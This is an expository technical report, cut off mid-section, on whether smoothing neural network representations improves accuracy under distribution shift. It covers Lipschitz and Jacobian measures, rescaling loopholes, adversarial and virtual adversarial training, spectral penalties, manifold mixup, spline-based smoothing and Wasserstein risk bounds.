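# Does smoothing learned representations help models under distribution shift?

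## What does it mean to smooth a representation, and which shifts are at issue?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In most networks, the earlier stages turn the input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called the *representation*, and the last stage, the *head*, turns that list into a prediction. If φ maps an input x to its representation and h is the head, the whole network is h(φ(x)). In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, φ(x) is a list of 2,048 numbers and h is a single linear layer that computes one weighted sum per class. The class with the highest sum is the prediction.

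Standard training adjusts a model's weights to minimise the average loss on the training data, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Accuracy on new data from the same source is *in-distribution accuracy*. But models are often used on data from a different source, such as another hospital, camera or year. This difference between the training data and later data is a *distribution shift*, and accuracy on the shifted data is *out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy*, which is usually lower than in-distribution accuracy.

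Many training methods try to raise out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by making the network smoother, so that small changes to the input or the representation have little effect on the output. Such a method helps only if it achieves higher OOD accuracy than standard training. A narrower gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy is not enough, because the gap also narrows when in-distribution accuracy falls. If in-distribution accuracy drops from 95% to 85% and OOD accuracy stays at 80%, the gap shrinks by two thirds.

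### How to measure smoothness

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". Two quantities make it exact. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so a small L means a smooth function. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring length, and the value of L depends on which norm one picks. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance.

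The *Jacobian* of φ at x is the matrix of derivatives of each number in the representation with respect to each number in the input. Its spectral norm is the greatest factor by which φ stretches a tiny step away from x. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is easier to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) explains that people often constrain the Frobenius norm instead for these reasons. For a differentiable function, the Lipschitz constant under the ℓ2 norm is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over the domain.

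*Global* smoothness limits how sharply the function can change over the whole space of possible inputs, most of which, for images, look like television static. *Local* smoothness limits this only near the data. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how far apart the two can be. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network would take too long, so they used the largest Jacobian norm at the training points as a lower bound and the product of the Lipschitz constants of all layers as an upper bound. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

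On a small two-dimensional problem, the lower bound was closer to the truth than the upper bound. The lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound 389.1, while a search over a million points of the input square gave 144.2. The lower bound came close because the function is steepest at the boundary between classes, and the training points lie near that boundary. An upper bound computed layer by layer may therefore be almost unrelated to how a network behaves on real inputs.

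Where the smoothness limit applies also affects what the network can learn. Rosca trained small networks to separate two interleaved crescents of points. A hard cap of 1 on the Lipschitz constant, enforced layer by layer and therefore over the whole plane, badly damaged the fit. A penalty on the gradient near the training points smoothed the function mostly there and left the fit largely intact. This is a difficult tradeoff under distribution shift, because the local penalty gives little control over the function where only the shifted data lie.

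### Four things that go by the name

Papers use "smooth" for at least four properties of a network, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

*Smoothness of the representation* means that the Jacobian of φ is small. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) penalised the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian in auto-encoders, which are networks that learn a representation by reconstructing their input from it.

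*Smoothness of the prediction* is the smoothness of the composed function h(φ(x)). By the chain rule, its Jacobian is the Jacobian of h times that of φ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the Lipschitz constants of h and φ. A smooth φ followed by a moderately steep head h therefore gives a smooth prediction. But a smooth prediction does not require a smooth φ, because the head can give zero weight to the coordinates of φ that change sharply.

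*Smoothness of the loss as a function of the input* also depends on the label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is close to zero wherever the network assigns nearly all its probability to the correct class. The loss can therefore be almost flat around a training point even if the class scores change rapidly there.

*Flatness* is smoothness of the loss as a function of the weights, measured by how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly and the inputs stay fixed. It is easily confused with the other three kinds of smoothness in the literature. For example, *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, lists *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which minimises the worst loss in a neighbourhood of the current weights, under Lipschitz regularisation. Flatness may be connected to smoothness in the inputs. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*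 (2023) relates the input Jacobian to the curvature of the loss in the weights, but the relation relies on an assumption, and the two remain different quantities. This report covers only smoothness with respect to inputs and representations.

### The scale of a representation is arbitrary

Take any network h(φ(x)). Replace φ by φ′ = φ/10 and replace the head by h′(z) = h(10z), a head that first multiplies what it receives by ten. Then

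h′(φ′(x)) = h(10 · φ(x)/10) = h(φ(x)),

so every prediction on every input is what it was before, and OOD accuracy cannot have moved. Yet the Jacobian of φ′ is ten times smaller than that of φ, and a penalty on its squared norm has fallen a hundredfold. Suppose two photographs had representations 5 apart and the head had a Lipschitz constant of 2, so that their scores could differ by at most 10. Now the representations are 0.5 apart, the head has a constant of 20, and the limit on the scores is still 10.

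Ordinary networks can do this simply by rescaling their weights. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) shows for a two-layer network. The same rescaling has undermined measures of flatness. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable in any quantity meant to predict accuracy on new data, but not as sufficient, because there are many other ways to write the same function with different weights.

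So a report that a method "halved the Jacobian norm of the representation" is uninformative unless we also know how the head changed. Scale matters in the same way for methods that perturb the representation instead of the input. If φ shrinks to φ/10, a perturbation of length 0.1 becomes ten times larger relative to the distances between examples.

There are several ways to close the loophole. The simplest is to measure the smoothness of the composed function, because the rescaling doesn't change its Jacobian. Another is to tie the head to φ. *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (2012) describes a version of the auto-encoder in which the decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix, so shrinking the encoder also shrinks the decoder and makes the reconstruction worse. A third way is to divide the scale out of the penalty. *Content-Style Identification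 via Differential Independence* (2026) does this in a penalty on the overlap between two Jacobians, so shrinking both matrices together leaves the penalty roughly unchanged, though the penalty was built for a different purpose, separating an image's content from its style.

A smoothing method can set a lower bound on variation as well as an upper bound. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) penalises a network when its estimated Lipschitz constant falls outside a chosen range, and uses the average Jacobian norm to detect whether the map has collapsed. The lower bound rules out collapse to a constant but still permits rescaling within the range.

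How strict a Lipschitz limit is also depends on the scale of the input. In Rosca's experiment with the crescents, the cap of 1 that ruined the fit did much less harm when she scaled up the inputs. A Lipschitz constant of 1 is a strict limit for pixel values between 0 and 1 but a loose one for the same pixels on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Which shifts

A dataset combines how often each input occurs, P(X), with how the label depends on the input, P(Y|X), which is called the *labelling rule*. A *covariate shift* changes P(X) but not the labelling rule, whereas a *concept shift* changes the rule. Five kinds of shift recur in the experiments, and they differ in what happens to the rule.

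| Shift | Everyday example | Labelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Fog or a dirty lens blurs the photographs | Fixed, while the object stays recognisable |
| New domain | A classifier trained on photographs meets sketches | Often fixed, not always |
| Broken spurious correlation | Cows stood on grass in the training pictures and stand on a beach in the new ones | Fixed for the whole picture, changed for the background alone |
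| Changed labelling rule | A hospital revises its treatment protocol, and the same readings now call for a different treatment | Changed |
| Inputs outside the support | A price model trained on small flats meets a castle | Not determined by the training data |

The protocol example comes from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), which describes *joint shifts*, where inputs and rule change together, as the most realistic category. New domains often involve such a mixture, and according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the standard benchmarks cover the whole range from covariate to concept shift. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) give an example where the change in the rule dominates. They trained a small network on 60 families of enzymes to predict the temperature at which enzymes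 lose their structure, then tested it on 120 other families. They estimated that most of its failure came from differences in the rule between families, and smoothing cannot give a network information about a rule that is missing from its training data.

A spurious correlation links the label to a *spurious* feature, one that merely accompanies it in the training data, such as the grass around a cow. A *core* feature, such as the cow's shape, determines the label. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that standard training readily picks up spurious features. If shape determines the label without error, the relationship between the full image and the label stays the same when the cow is on a beach. If labels are noisy, that relationship may change, because the grass gave extra information about the label in training that is missing on the beach.

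A representation can also turn one kind of shift into another. Chen and Xia's definitions apply to both raw inputs and representations. If φ keeps the background and discards the animal, the rule from φ(x) to the label changes at the beach, even though the rule from x to the label does not. The head then has to handle a concept shift that φ created.

The *support* of the training data is, roughly, the region where training inputs occur, and prediction beyond it is *extrapolation*. Chen and Xia point out that the training distribution gives no definite meaning to the claim that the labelling rule "stays the same" outside the support, because it determines conditional probabilities only where it puts some mass. Elsewhere, any value is consistent with the data. Assuming smoothness is one way to choose among these values, and whether the choice is correct depends on the task.

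### Why smoothing might help, and why it might not

Smoothing might help because nearby inputs usually share a label. A photograph with a little noise added still shows the same dog, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake. Suppose the score of the correct class leads the runner-up by m, and this lead changes by at most L for each unit of movement in the input. Then no movement shorter than m/L can change the answer. With a lead of 2 and L = 4, the input must move by at least half a unit. If a distribution shift consists of many such small movements, a smoother network, meaning one with a smaller L, should lose less accuracy if its leads stay the same. The theorems on shift make this argument precise under certain conditions. However, training for smoothness can shrink m along with L.

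A shift can also be large, however. A sketch of a dog is very far from any photograph of one, pixel by pixel. Even harmless changes can be large in ℓ2 distance, because brightening a whole picture, or sliding a picture of a picket fence sideways by a few pixels, changes a great many pixel values. Rosca and colleagues object to ℓ2 limits on image models on the grounds that ℓ2 distance does not track what matters in natural images.

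Some small changes to an input change its label. A short pen stroke turns a 3 into an 8, and the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review. If a network is so smooth that its answer stays the same across such a change, it is wrong either before or after it. In the extreme case, a constant function is perfectly smooth but useless because it gives every input the same answer. Rosca and colleagues cite work by Jacobsen and others that attributes part of the weakness of image classifiers to insensitivity to changes that should alter the answer. Rosca and colleagues also report that robustness methods lower the Lipschitz constant, and that accuracy drops sharply once the constant gets too low.

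Explicit smoothing may also add little. Khromov and Singh trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, without a smoothness term. Their bounds on the Lipschitz constant rose until the network was just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as width increased further. They suggest that this built-in smoothing might be why explicit Lipschitz penalties have found rather limited use outside a few specialities. However, their experiment compared widths on ordinary test data, so it does not settle what happens under a shift.

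Most of the disagreement is about how to measure distance between inputs. Rosca and colleagues would require a network to be smooth in a learned space, where pictures of cats lie close to pictures of dogs, rather than in raw pixels. In this report's notation, that means a smooth head on top of a φ that already maps the foggy photograph close to the clear one. But φ learned its distances from the training data, and smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that those distances will still be meaningful for later data.

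## How do the main smoothing methods work?

Most smoothing methods leave the network's architecture unchanged and modify the objective that training minimises. Each step of standard training needs a forward pass, which computes the prediction and its loss, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight. A backward pass can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, and several of the methods below use it to find where small changes to the input have a large effect. The amount of computation a method adds depends mostly on how many extra passes it needs. The methods also differ in how they measure distance, with some limiting the effect of small changes to the pixels and others the effect of small changes to a hidden representation.

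### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the most damaging version of it within a small distance. Write θ for the weights, ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss on input x with label y, and ε for the perturbation radius. Training then solves

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

For a deep network the inner maximum has no formula, so the standard algorithm searches for it with projected gradient steps (the literature says PGD, for projected gradient descent, although the steps on δ climb):

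1. Take a training example x and a starting perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ, and move δ a short way along it, so that the loss rises.
3. If δ has left the allowed region, move it back to the nearest allowed point. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, a δ of length 0.15 shrinks by a third.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times.
5. Update the weights with an ordinary gradient step, using the loss at x + δ.

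Step 5 treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is continuously differentiable and δ maximises it exactly, the gradient computed with δ held fixed gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, because ReLU is not differentiable at zero and K steps find only an approximate maximum. The worst-case loss still fell consistently in that paper's experiments.

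The choice of norm changes which perturbation is worst. Suppose the gradient of the loss at x is (3, 4). Under an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the worst single step follows the gradient, δ = (0.06, 0.08), and raises the loss by about 0.5. Under an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which limits each coordinate separately, the worst step uses only the signs of the gradient, δ = (0.1, 0.1), and raises the loss by about 0.7.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, split the objective into two terms. For each example,

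max ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + max [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)].

The first term is the standard training loss, and the second measures how much a small perturbation can raise it. The split is exact because ℓ(x) doesn't depend on δ, so adversarial training is standard training plus a smoothness penalty on the loss. The penalty has no adjustable weight, so only the radius ε controls how strongly training encourages smoothness.

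The search takes a lot of computation. Each of the K steps takes a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update takes one more of each, so *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) puts the total at K + 1 times the computation of standard training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the factor as K, leaving out the final update. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), training a wide ResNet with K = 7 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, took about four days on one graphics card.

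Cutting the number of perturbation steps, K, to 1 reduces computation, but models trained with the usual single-step methods fail against multi-step attacks. *FreeLB* (2019), a paper on adversarial training for language understanding, cites evidence that even multi-step training leaves a very irregular loss surface when K is small. "Free" adversarial training instead computes the gradients for the weights and the input in a single backward pass and updates both at once. It trains on each batch m times in a row, so that each image gets several perturbation steps, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. This keeps total computation close to that of standard training.

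### Virtual adversarial training

Adversarial training needs the label to know which direction is damaging. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement. Their method, VAT, compares the network's prediction at x with its own prediction at x + r, and penalises the largest difference it can find within the radius. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

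KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], summed over the classes y,

which is zero if the two sets of class probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The objective is

average loss on labelled data + α × average of max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + r)).

The method is called "virtual" because it uses the network's current prediction in place of the label, so the second average can include unlabelled inputs. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) shows the effect on a toy problem with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in the plane. Early in training, the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster. The penalty was largest near the boundaries between these labels, and training pushed the boundaries away until points in the same cluster tended to share a label. The method is still used to adapt to unlabelled data from a new domain, for example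 in *CPDA* (Ott and Mutschler, 2026).

Finding the worst r is harder than in adversarial training. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero at r = 0, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore used the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Under this approximation, the worst r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Computing eigenvectors exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the input's length. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, that cube is about 29 billion.

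*Power iteration* avoids this. It multiplies a random vector by H and rescales the result to length 1, as often as needed. If H has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and the vector starts with equal parts along both eigenvectors, the parts are in the ratio 10 to 1 after one round and 100 to 1 after two. The algorithm never builds H either, because a gradient taken a tiny distance ξ from x gives the product directly. With one round of power iteration, the whole procedure is:

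1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + r)) with respect to r, at r = ξd. The 2017 experiments used ξ = 10⁻⁶.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ε. The result is r.
4. Update the weights to reduce the KL divergence between the prediction at x, held fixed, and the prediction at x + r.

As in adversarial training, the update treats r as a constant, even though r depends on the weights. In the 2015 experiments, the regularisation didn't work well when the update included this dependence, because the gradient through r was too volatile.

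With K rounds of power iteration, a training step takes K + 2 backward passes: K to find r, one for the penalty and one for the loss on labelled data. More than one round brought little benefit, and with one round VAT takes about three times as much computation as standard training.

A random perturbation would take less compute, but it is much less likely to hit the steep direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 1/3,072 of its squared length along any given eigenvector. Miyato and colleagues explain that VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue, while random perturbation penalises the sum of all the eigenvalues. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, the error was 6.67% with no smoothing penalty, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with VAT. These results show that the direction matters in-distribution, but they don't test whether it matters under a shift.

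VAT also closes the rescaling loophole, because it uses only the predictions at x and x + r.

### VAT on logistic regression

Logistic regression is a network with no hidden layers, which makes the VAT penalty easy to compute by hand. The model gives the first of two classes the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)).

Moving the input by r changes the score w·x by w·r. Within a radius of ε this is at most ε‖w‖, which the model reaches when r points along w or directly against it. For a small change t in the score, the KL divergence is about ½p(1 − p)t². The penalty is therefore about

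½ p(1 − p) ‖w‖² ε²,

the formula that Miyato and colleagues give. Take w = (3, 4), so that ‖w‖ = 5, and ε = 0.1. At a point on the boundary, where p = 0.5, the penalty is ½ × 0.25 × 25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.031. At a point with p = 0.99 it is ½ × 0.0099 × 25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0012, or 25 times less. So VAT hardly smooths the model where it is confident.

Unlike VAT, adversarial training uses the label, so its effect on a confident point depends on whether the prediction is correct. With the same w and ε, the worst perturbation moves the score by 0.5. At p = 0.5, this raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.97. At p = 0.99, the loss rises by only 0.0065 if the label is the predicted class, but by 0.50 if it is the other class. VAT's penalty at p = 0.99 is about 0.0012 in both cases. This matters little for a labelled point, because the ordinary loss corrects the mistake. For an unlabelled point, VAT does little to change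 a confident wrong prediction.

A model can also lower its VAT penalty by becoming steeper. Suppose a point is at distance 0.2 from the boundary, again with ε = 0.1. With ‖w‖ = 5, its score is 1 and the exact KL penalty is about 0.026. With ‖w‖ = 50, its score is 10, and the worst perturbation only lowers it to 5, so the model still assigns over 99% to the same class. The penalty falls to about 0.0064, although the score now changes ten times as fast. VAT therefore favors a boundary that stays away from the data, but the network may be very steep in the gap between them.

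### Penalising the Jacobian of φ

Both methods so far act on the output of the whole network. To smooth the representation itself, one can add the size of its Jacobian to the loss:

average loss + λ × average of ‖J_φ(x)‖²_F,

where F marks the Frobenius norm and λ sets the strength. This is the penalty that Rifai and colleagues used in their auto-encoders. It needs no labels. Rosca and colleagues describe a more general form for a network with a single output, which penalises the squared difference between ‖∇f(x)‖² and a target c². With c = 0 it discourages any change, while a positive c also penalises slopes that are too shallow. One can apply it at the data, in a neighbourhood of the data, or on lines between real and generated examples.

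Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass for each number in the representation, which for ResNet-50 means 2,048 passes per example. A standard shortcut multiplies the Jacobian by a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of vᵀJ then equals ‖J‖²_F on average and takes only one backward pass to compute. But training still has to differentiate this quantity with respect to the weights, which means differentiating through a derivative. The memory and time this takes are the main practical objection to Jacobian penalties. Another shortcut adds up the Jacobian norms of the separate layers. Miyato and colleagues cite an earlier method that did this but didn't lower the test error much, possibly because the approximation was too crude.

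### Limiting the weights instead

A limit on the weights avoids derivatives with respect to the input altogether. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, derive such a penalty for φ from a lower bound on the *adversarial distance*, the length of the shortest perturbation that changes a correct answer. For a linear head, the bound says

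adversarial distance ≥ (distance from φ(x) to the head's decision boundary) / (largest spectral norm of J_φ near x).

The m/L argument for smoothing also applies here, with m as the distance to the boundary and L as the steepness of φ alone.

The bound suggests penalising its denominator, but the largest norm in a whole neighbourhood is hard to compute. Yang and colleagues relaxed the problem in stages. They first replaced the maximum over the neighbourhood with the norm at x itself. They then bounded that norm by the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which is valid if the activation function has a slope of at most 1, as ReLU does. Finally they replaced the product with a sum of squares, which is easier to differentiate:

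(γ/2) Σ σ_max(W_l)², summed over all layers l before the head.

Here γ is the strength and σ_max(W) is the greatest factor by which the matrix W stretches a vector.

This expression no longer depends on the input x, so a penalty that started from local smoothness near one example is now global. It also has the looseness that Khromov and Singh measured in layer-by-layer bounds. The sum depends on how the singular values are distributed across layers, even when their product is fixed. Three layers with singular values 2, 2 and 2 give the same bound on φ as layers with 8, 1 and 1, since both products are 8, but the sums of squares are 12 and 66. A ReLU network can therefore lower the penalty by rebalancing its layers without changing its function.

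The method takes little compute because it needs only power iteration on the weight matrices, with no extra passes through the network. The weights change slowly, so Yang and colleagues ran a single round of power iteration every 24 updates when they trained a ResNet-18. They applied the penalty only during the last fifth of training.

Spectral limits can also be hard constraints. *Spectral normalisation* divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value inside the forward pass, so training differentiates through the division. A projection method instead divides the weights after each update. *Parseval networks* push the matrices towards orthogonality, a stricter condition that also prevents a layer from collapsing some directions.

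### Why stop at the feature layer?

An older version of the spectral penalty sums over all layers, including the head. This makes sense if the whole network is used after training, but often the final layers are discarded, and any smoothness the penalty created in them is lost. In transfer learning, one trains a network on a large dataset, then replaces the head with a new one fitted to another task. In self-supervised learning, which trains φ without labels, the final layers are also used only during training.

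A penalty on all layers can act mostly by shrinking the head. Yang and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with one hidden layer on four points in the plane, arranged so that no straight line separates the classes. The penalty failed to control the hidden layer. When they penalised only the hidden layer, the penalty did control it, the head grew, and the decision boundary moved further from the points. Shrinking the head does not improve the bound above, because dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

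On handwritten digits, the head was then replaced with a new one fitted without any penalty. The representations trained with the feature-layer penalty gave larger adversarial distances than those from standard training or from the penalty on all layers, and lost no accuracy. For transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, every variant reached about 96% accuracy, but robustness differed greatly. Robustness was best when the penalty was applied only during pre-training. Applying it during fine-tuning usually did harm. The gains in self-supervised learning, the setting that motivated the method, were small and came mostly from the most vulnerable images.

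The rescaling problem remains. Shrinking φ lowers the penalty but also brings φ(x) closer to the boundary, so the bound stays the same. Yang and colleagues chose not to control the representation's scale, reasoning that the new head can compensate for it. But they measured adversarial distance in the input, which rescaling can't improve. Their experiments contain no shifted data, so the case for using this method under distribution shift depends on the assumption that a larger adversarial distance also helps there.

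### Mixing hidden states

Interpolation methods smooth the network between examples instead of around each one. *Mixup*, the original method, averages two inputs and trains the network to predict the average of their labels. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, moved the averaging into the hidden layers. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a layer k at random from a chosen set, which may include the input.
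2. Run a batch of examples through the network up to layer k.
3. Pair each example with another from the same batch, and mix their hidden states as λa + (1 − λ)b. Mix their labels in the same proportion.
4. Run the mixed states through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss against the mixed labels and update all the weights, including those before layer k.

The proportion λ is random. Write g_k for the layers up to k and f_k for the rest, so that at the last hidden layer g_k is φ and f_k is the head. The method then minimises the average, over pairs, proportions and layers, of

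ℓ(f_k(λg_k(x) + (1 − λ)g_k(x′)), λy + (1 − λ)y′).

If λ = 0.7 and the two images show a dog and a cat, the target is 70% dog and 30% cat. A network that meets this target for every λ moves from one prediction to the other at a constant rate. The method thus controls the slope of the network's predictions without computing it. It adds almost no computation, since every example still takes one forward and one backward pass. It needs labels, or some substitute for them, because step 3 mixes them.

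Mixing also changes the representation below layer k. Two pairs of images can produce nearly the same mixed state but different mixed labels, and the network can fit both labels only by rearranging its hidden states. Verma and colleagues prove that, in an idealised network flexible enough to fit any function, the loss can reach zero when the hidden layer has at least d − 1 dimensions for d classes. At zero loss, the layers after the mixing compute a linear function, and the hidden states within each class do not vary along d − 1 directions.

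The singular values of a class's hidden states measure how far the states spread in different directions, so they can be used to check for this "flattening". On handwritten digits, the values other than the largest summed to 78.67 without a smoothing method, 66.89 with input mixup and 40.98 with manifold mixup. On CIFAR-10, one ResNet's test error fell from 4.83% to 3.82% with input mixup and to 2.95% with manifold mixup. Flattening removes variation within a class, and whether that helps on new data depends on whether the labels there depend on the variation removed.

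Some methods for domain generalisation use interpolation differently, applying a smoothness penalty at mixtures of examples from several training domains.

### Perturbing hidden states and word embeddings

Text doesn't allow small changes to the input, because there is no word 1% of the way from "good" to "bad". But a language model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and those numbers can move by any amount. Adversarial training for text therefore adds the perturbation there:

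min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(e(x) + δ), y),

where e(x) is the sequence of embeddings and f is the rest of the network. Yi and colleagues train their text models in the manner of *FreeLB*. The perturbed embeddings usually match no actual word, so training smooths the network at points that no text can reach. The hope is that this also makes it less sensitive to real changes of wording.

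The same recipe works at any hidden layer, and which part of the model becomes smooth depends on the layer. Perturbing φ(x) tests only how sensitive the head is. If the head is linear and there are two classes, the inner maximum has a formula. The worst δ of length ε lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Perturbing φ(x) does not limit how sharply φ responds to the pixels, so two nearly identical photographs can still have representations far apart, each with a smooth region around it.

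Because the scale of φ is arbitrary, training can also reduce the effect of a fixed-radius perturbation by making φ larger instead of making the head smoother. One remedy is to set the radius relative to the norm of the representation, and another is to normalise the representation before perturbing it.

Perturbing a late layer takes less compute, since the search needs passes only through the layers above it. Random perturbations take even less. The most familiar example is *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen hidden numbers to zero during training. Rosca and colleagues count it as a smoothing method because it makes the network less sensitive to small changes. But like random noise on the input, it doesn't involve a search for the steepest direction.

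### Smoothing along a spline

A recent design combines ideas from interpolation and derivative penalties. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and colleagues (2025), in *DReS*, adapted it from coded computing, a way to recover the result of a computation when some of the machines running it fail. The method first went by the name coded smoothing, and DReS stands for dual reconstruction smoothing. It relies on the *natural cubic spline*, which is the curve through a given set of points that bends least, in the sense of having the smallest integral of its squared second derivative. For each batch of training examples, the method:

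1. assigns each example a fixed position on the interval from −1 to 1 and fits a spline through them, which gives a curve in the input space;
2. reads off new inputs from the curve, at positions between the original ones;
3. runs the network on these new inputs;
4. fits a second spline through the resulting outputs and reads off its values at the original positions.

Step 4 gives a second prediction for every example, reconstructed from its neighbours on the curve. If the output changes too abruptly, the second spline misses the detail and the reconstruction is poor. The objective is

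(1 − μ) × (loss of the ordinary predictions) + μ × (loss of the reconstructed predictions),

with μ between 0 and 1. The spline step itself uses no labels, because each reconstructed prediction belongs to an original example and can go into whatever loss the task already has. It therefore also suits self-supervised learning, where manifold mixup has no labels to mix.

Moradi and colleagues prove that the gap between the network's output along the curve and its reconstruction is small if the output's second derivative along the curve is small. Conversely, a small gap limits a measure of the fourth derivative. By the chain rule, the second derivative has one part from the network's curvature and another from the network's slope multiplied by the curve's bend, so the method can penalise even a linear network for being steep. It does not directly limit the network's output off the curve.

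DReS adds roughly one forward pass and a little spline arithmetic. In Moradi and colleagues' timings, the backward pass of an explicit gradient penalty was more than ten times slower than that of DReS. They also fitted linear classifiers to representations from five self-supervised methods. DReS improved all five by 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, which don't involve distribution shift. In the supervised experiments, DReS worked best when applied to the whole network, so it smoothed the prediction rather than φ in particular.

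### The methods compared

The costs below are relative to standard training, and K is the number of search steps.

| Method | What it smooths | Where | Labels needed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Loss | Within ε of each data point | Yes | About K + 1 times; close to 1 in the "free" version |
| VAT | Prediction | Within ε of each data point, labelled or not | No | About 3 times |
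| Jacobian penalty on φ | φ | At data points | No | High, because training differentiates through a derivative |
| Spectral penalty up to the feature layer | φ | Everywhere | No | No extra passes |
| Manifold mixup | Prediction, as a function of a hidden state | Between data points | Yes | Almost none |
| Worst-case perturbation of hidden states or embeddings | Loss, as a function of the hidden state | Within ε of each data point's hidden state | Yes | Up to K + 1 times, less at late layers |
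| DReS | Any chosen part: φ or the prediction | Between data points, along a curve through the batch | No | About one extra forward pass |

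## What do the theorems guarantee?

Turning the argument for smoothing into a guarantee requires a measure of how far the data have moved, usually the *Wasserstein distance* W₁. If the training and shifted distributions were two piles of sand of equal weight, W₁ would be the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other.

### The basic bound

Write ℓ(x) for a network's expected loss at the input x, averaged over the labels that x can have. The average of ℓ over a distribution is the *risk* under that distribution. Let P be the training distribution, Q the shifted one, and L the Lipschitz constant of ℓ. A plan for moving the sand pairs each x from P with some x′ from Q, so

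risk under Q − risk under P = average of [ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)] ≤ L × average of ‖x′ − x‖.

This holds for every plan, including the cheapest one, whose average distance is W₁. Therefore

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + L · W₁(P, Q).

If the training risk is 0.2, L is 0.5 and the data move by 0.6 on average, the shifted risk is at most 0.5. Halving L lowers this limit to 0.35 if the training risk stays at 0.2. But if smoothing also raises the training risk to 0.4, the limit is 0.55, a weaker guarantee than the original 0.5.

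The bound limits the loss, but may only weakly constrain accuracy. With the cross-entropy loss, every wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so an expected loss of 0.5 only guarantees an error rate of at most 72%. A smaller upper bound also doesn't imply a smaller expected loss, so a network with a bound of 0.5 may do better on the shifted data than one with a bound of 0.35.

The derivation uses the same function ℓ for P and Q, so the labelling rule must stay fixed. If a hospital revises its treatment protocol but its patients stay the same, the inputs do not move and W₁ is zero, yet the loss can rise from its minimum to its maximum. The labelling rule must also vary gradually wherever the data move. Since ℓ depends on the label as well as the prediction, it can jump at a boundary between true classes even if the network is very smooth there.

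### When the bound is exact

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, study the worst case over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. They measure the distance on inputs and labels jointly, so labels may move too. If a function f predicts a number y and the loss depends on f(x) − y, the Lipschitz constant of the whole loss is at most

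(Lipschitz constant of the loss) × (Lipschitz constant of f + 1).

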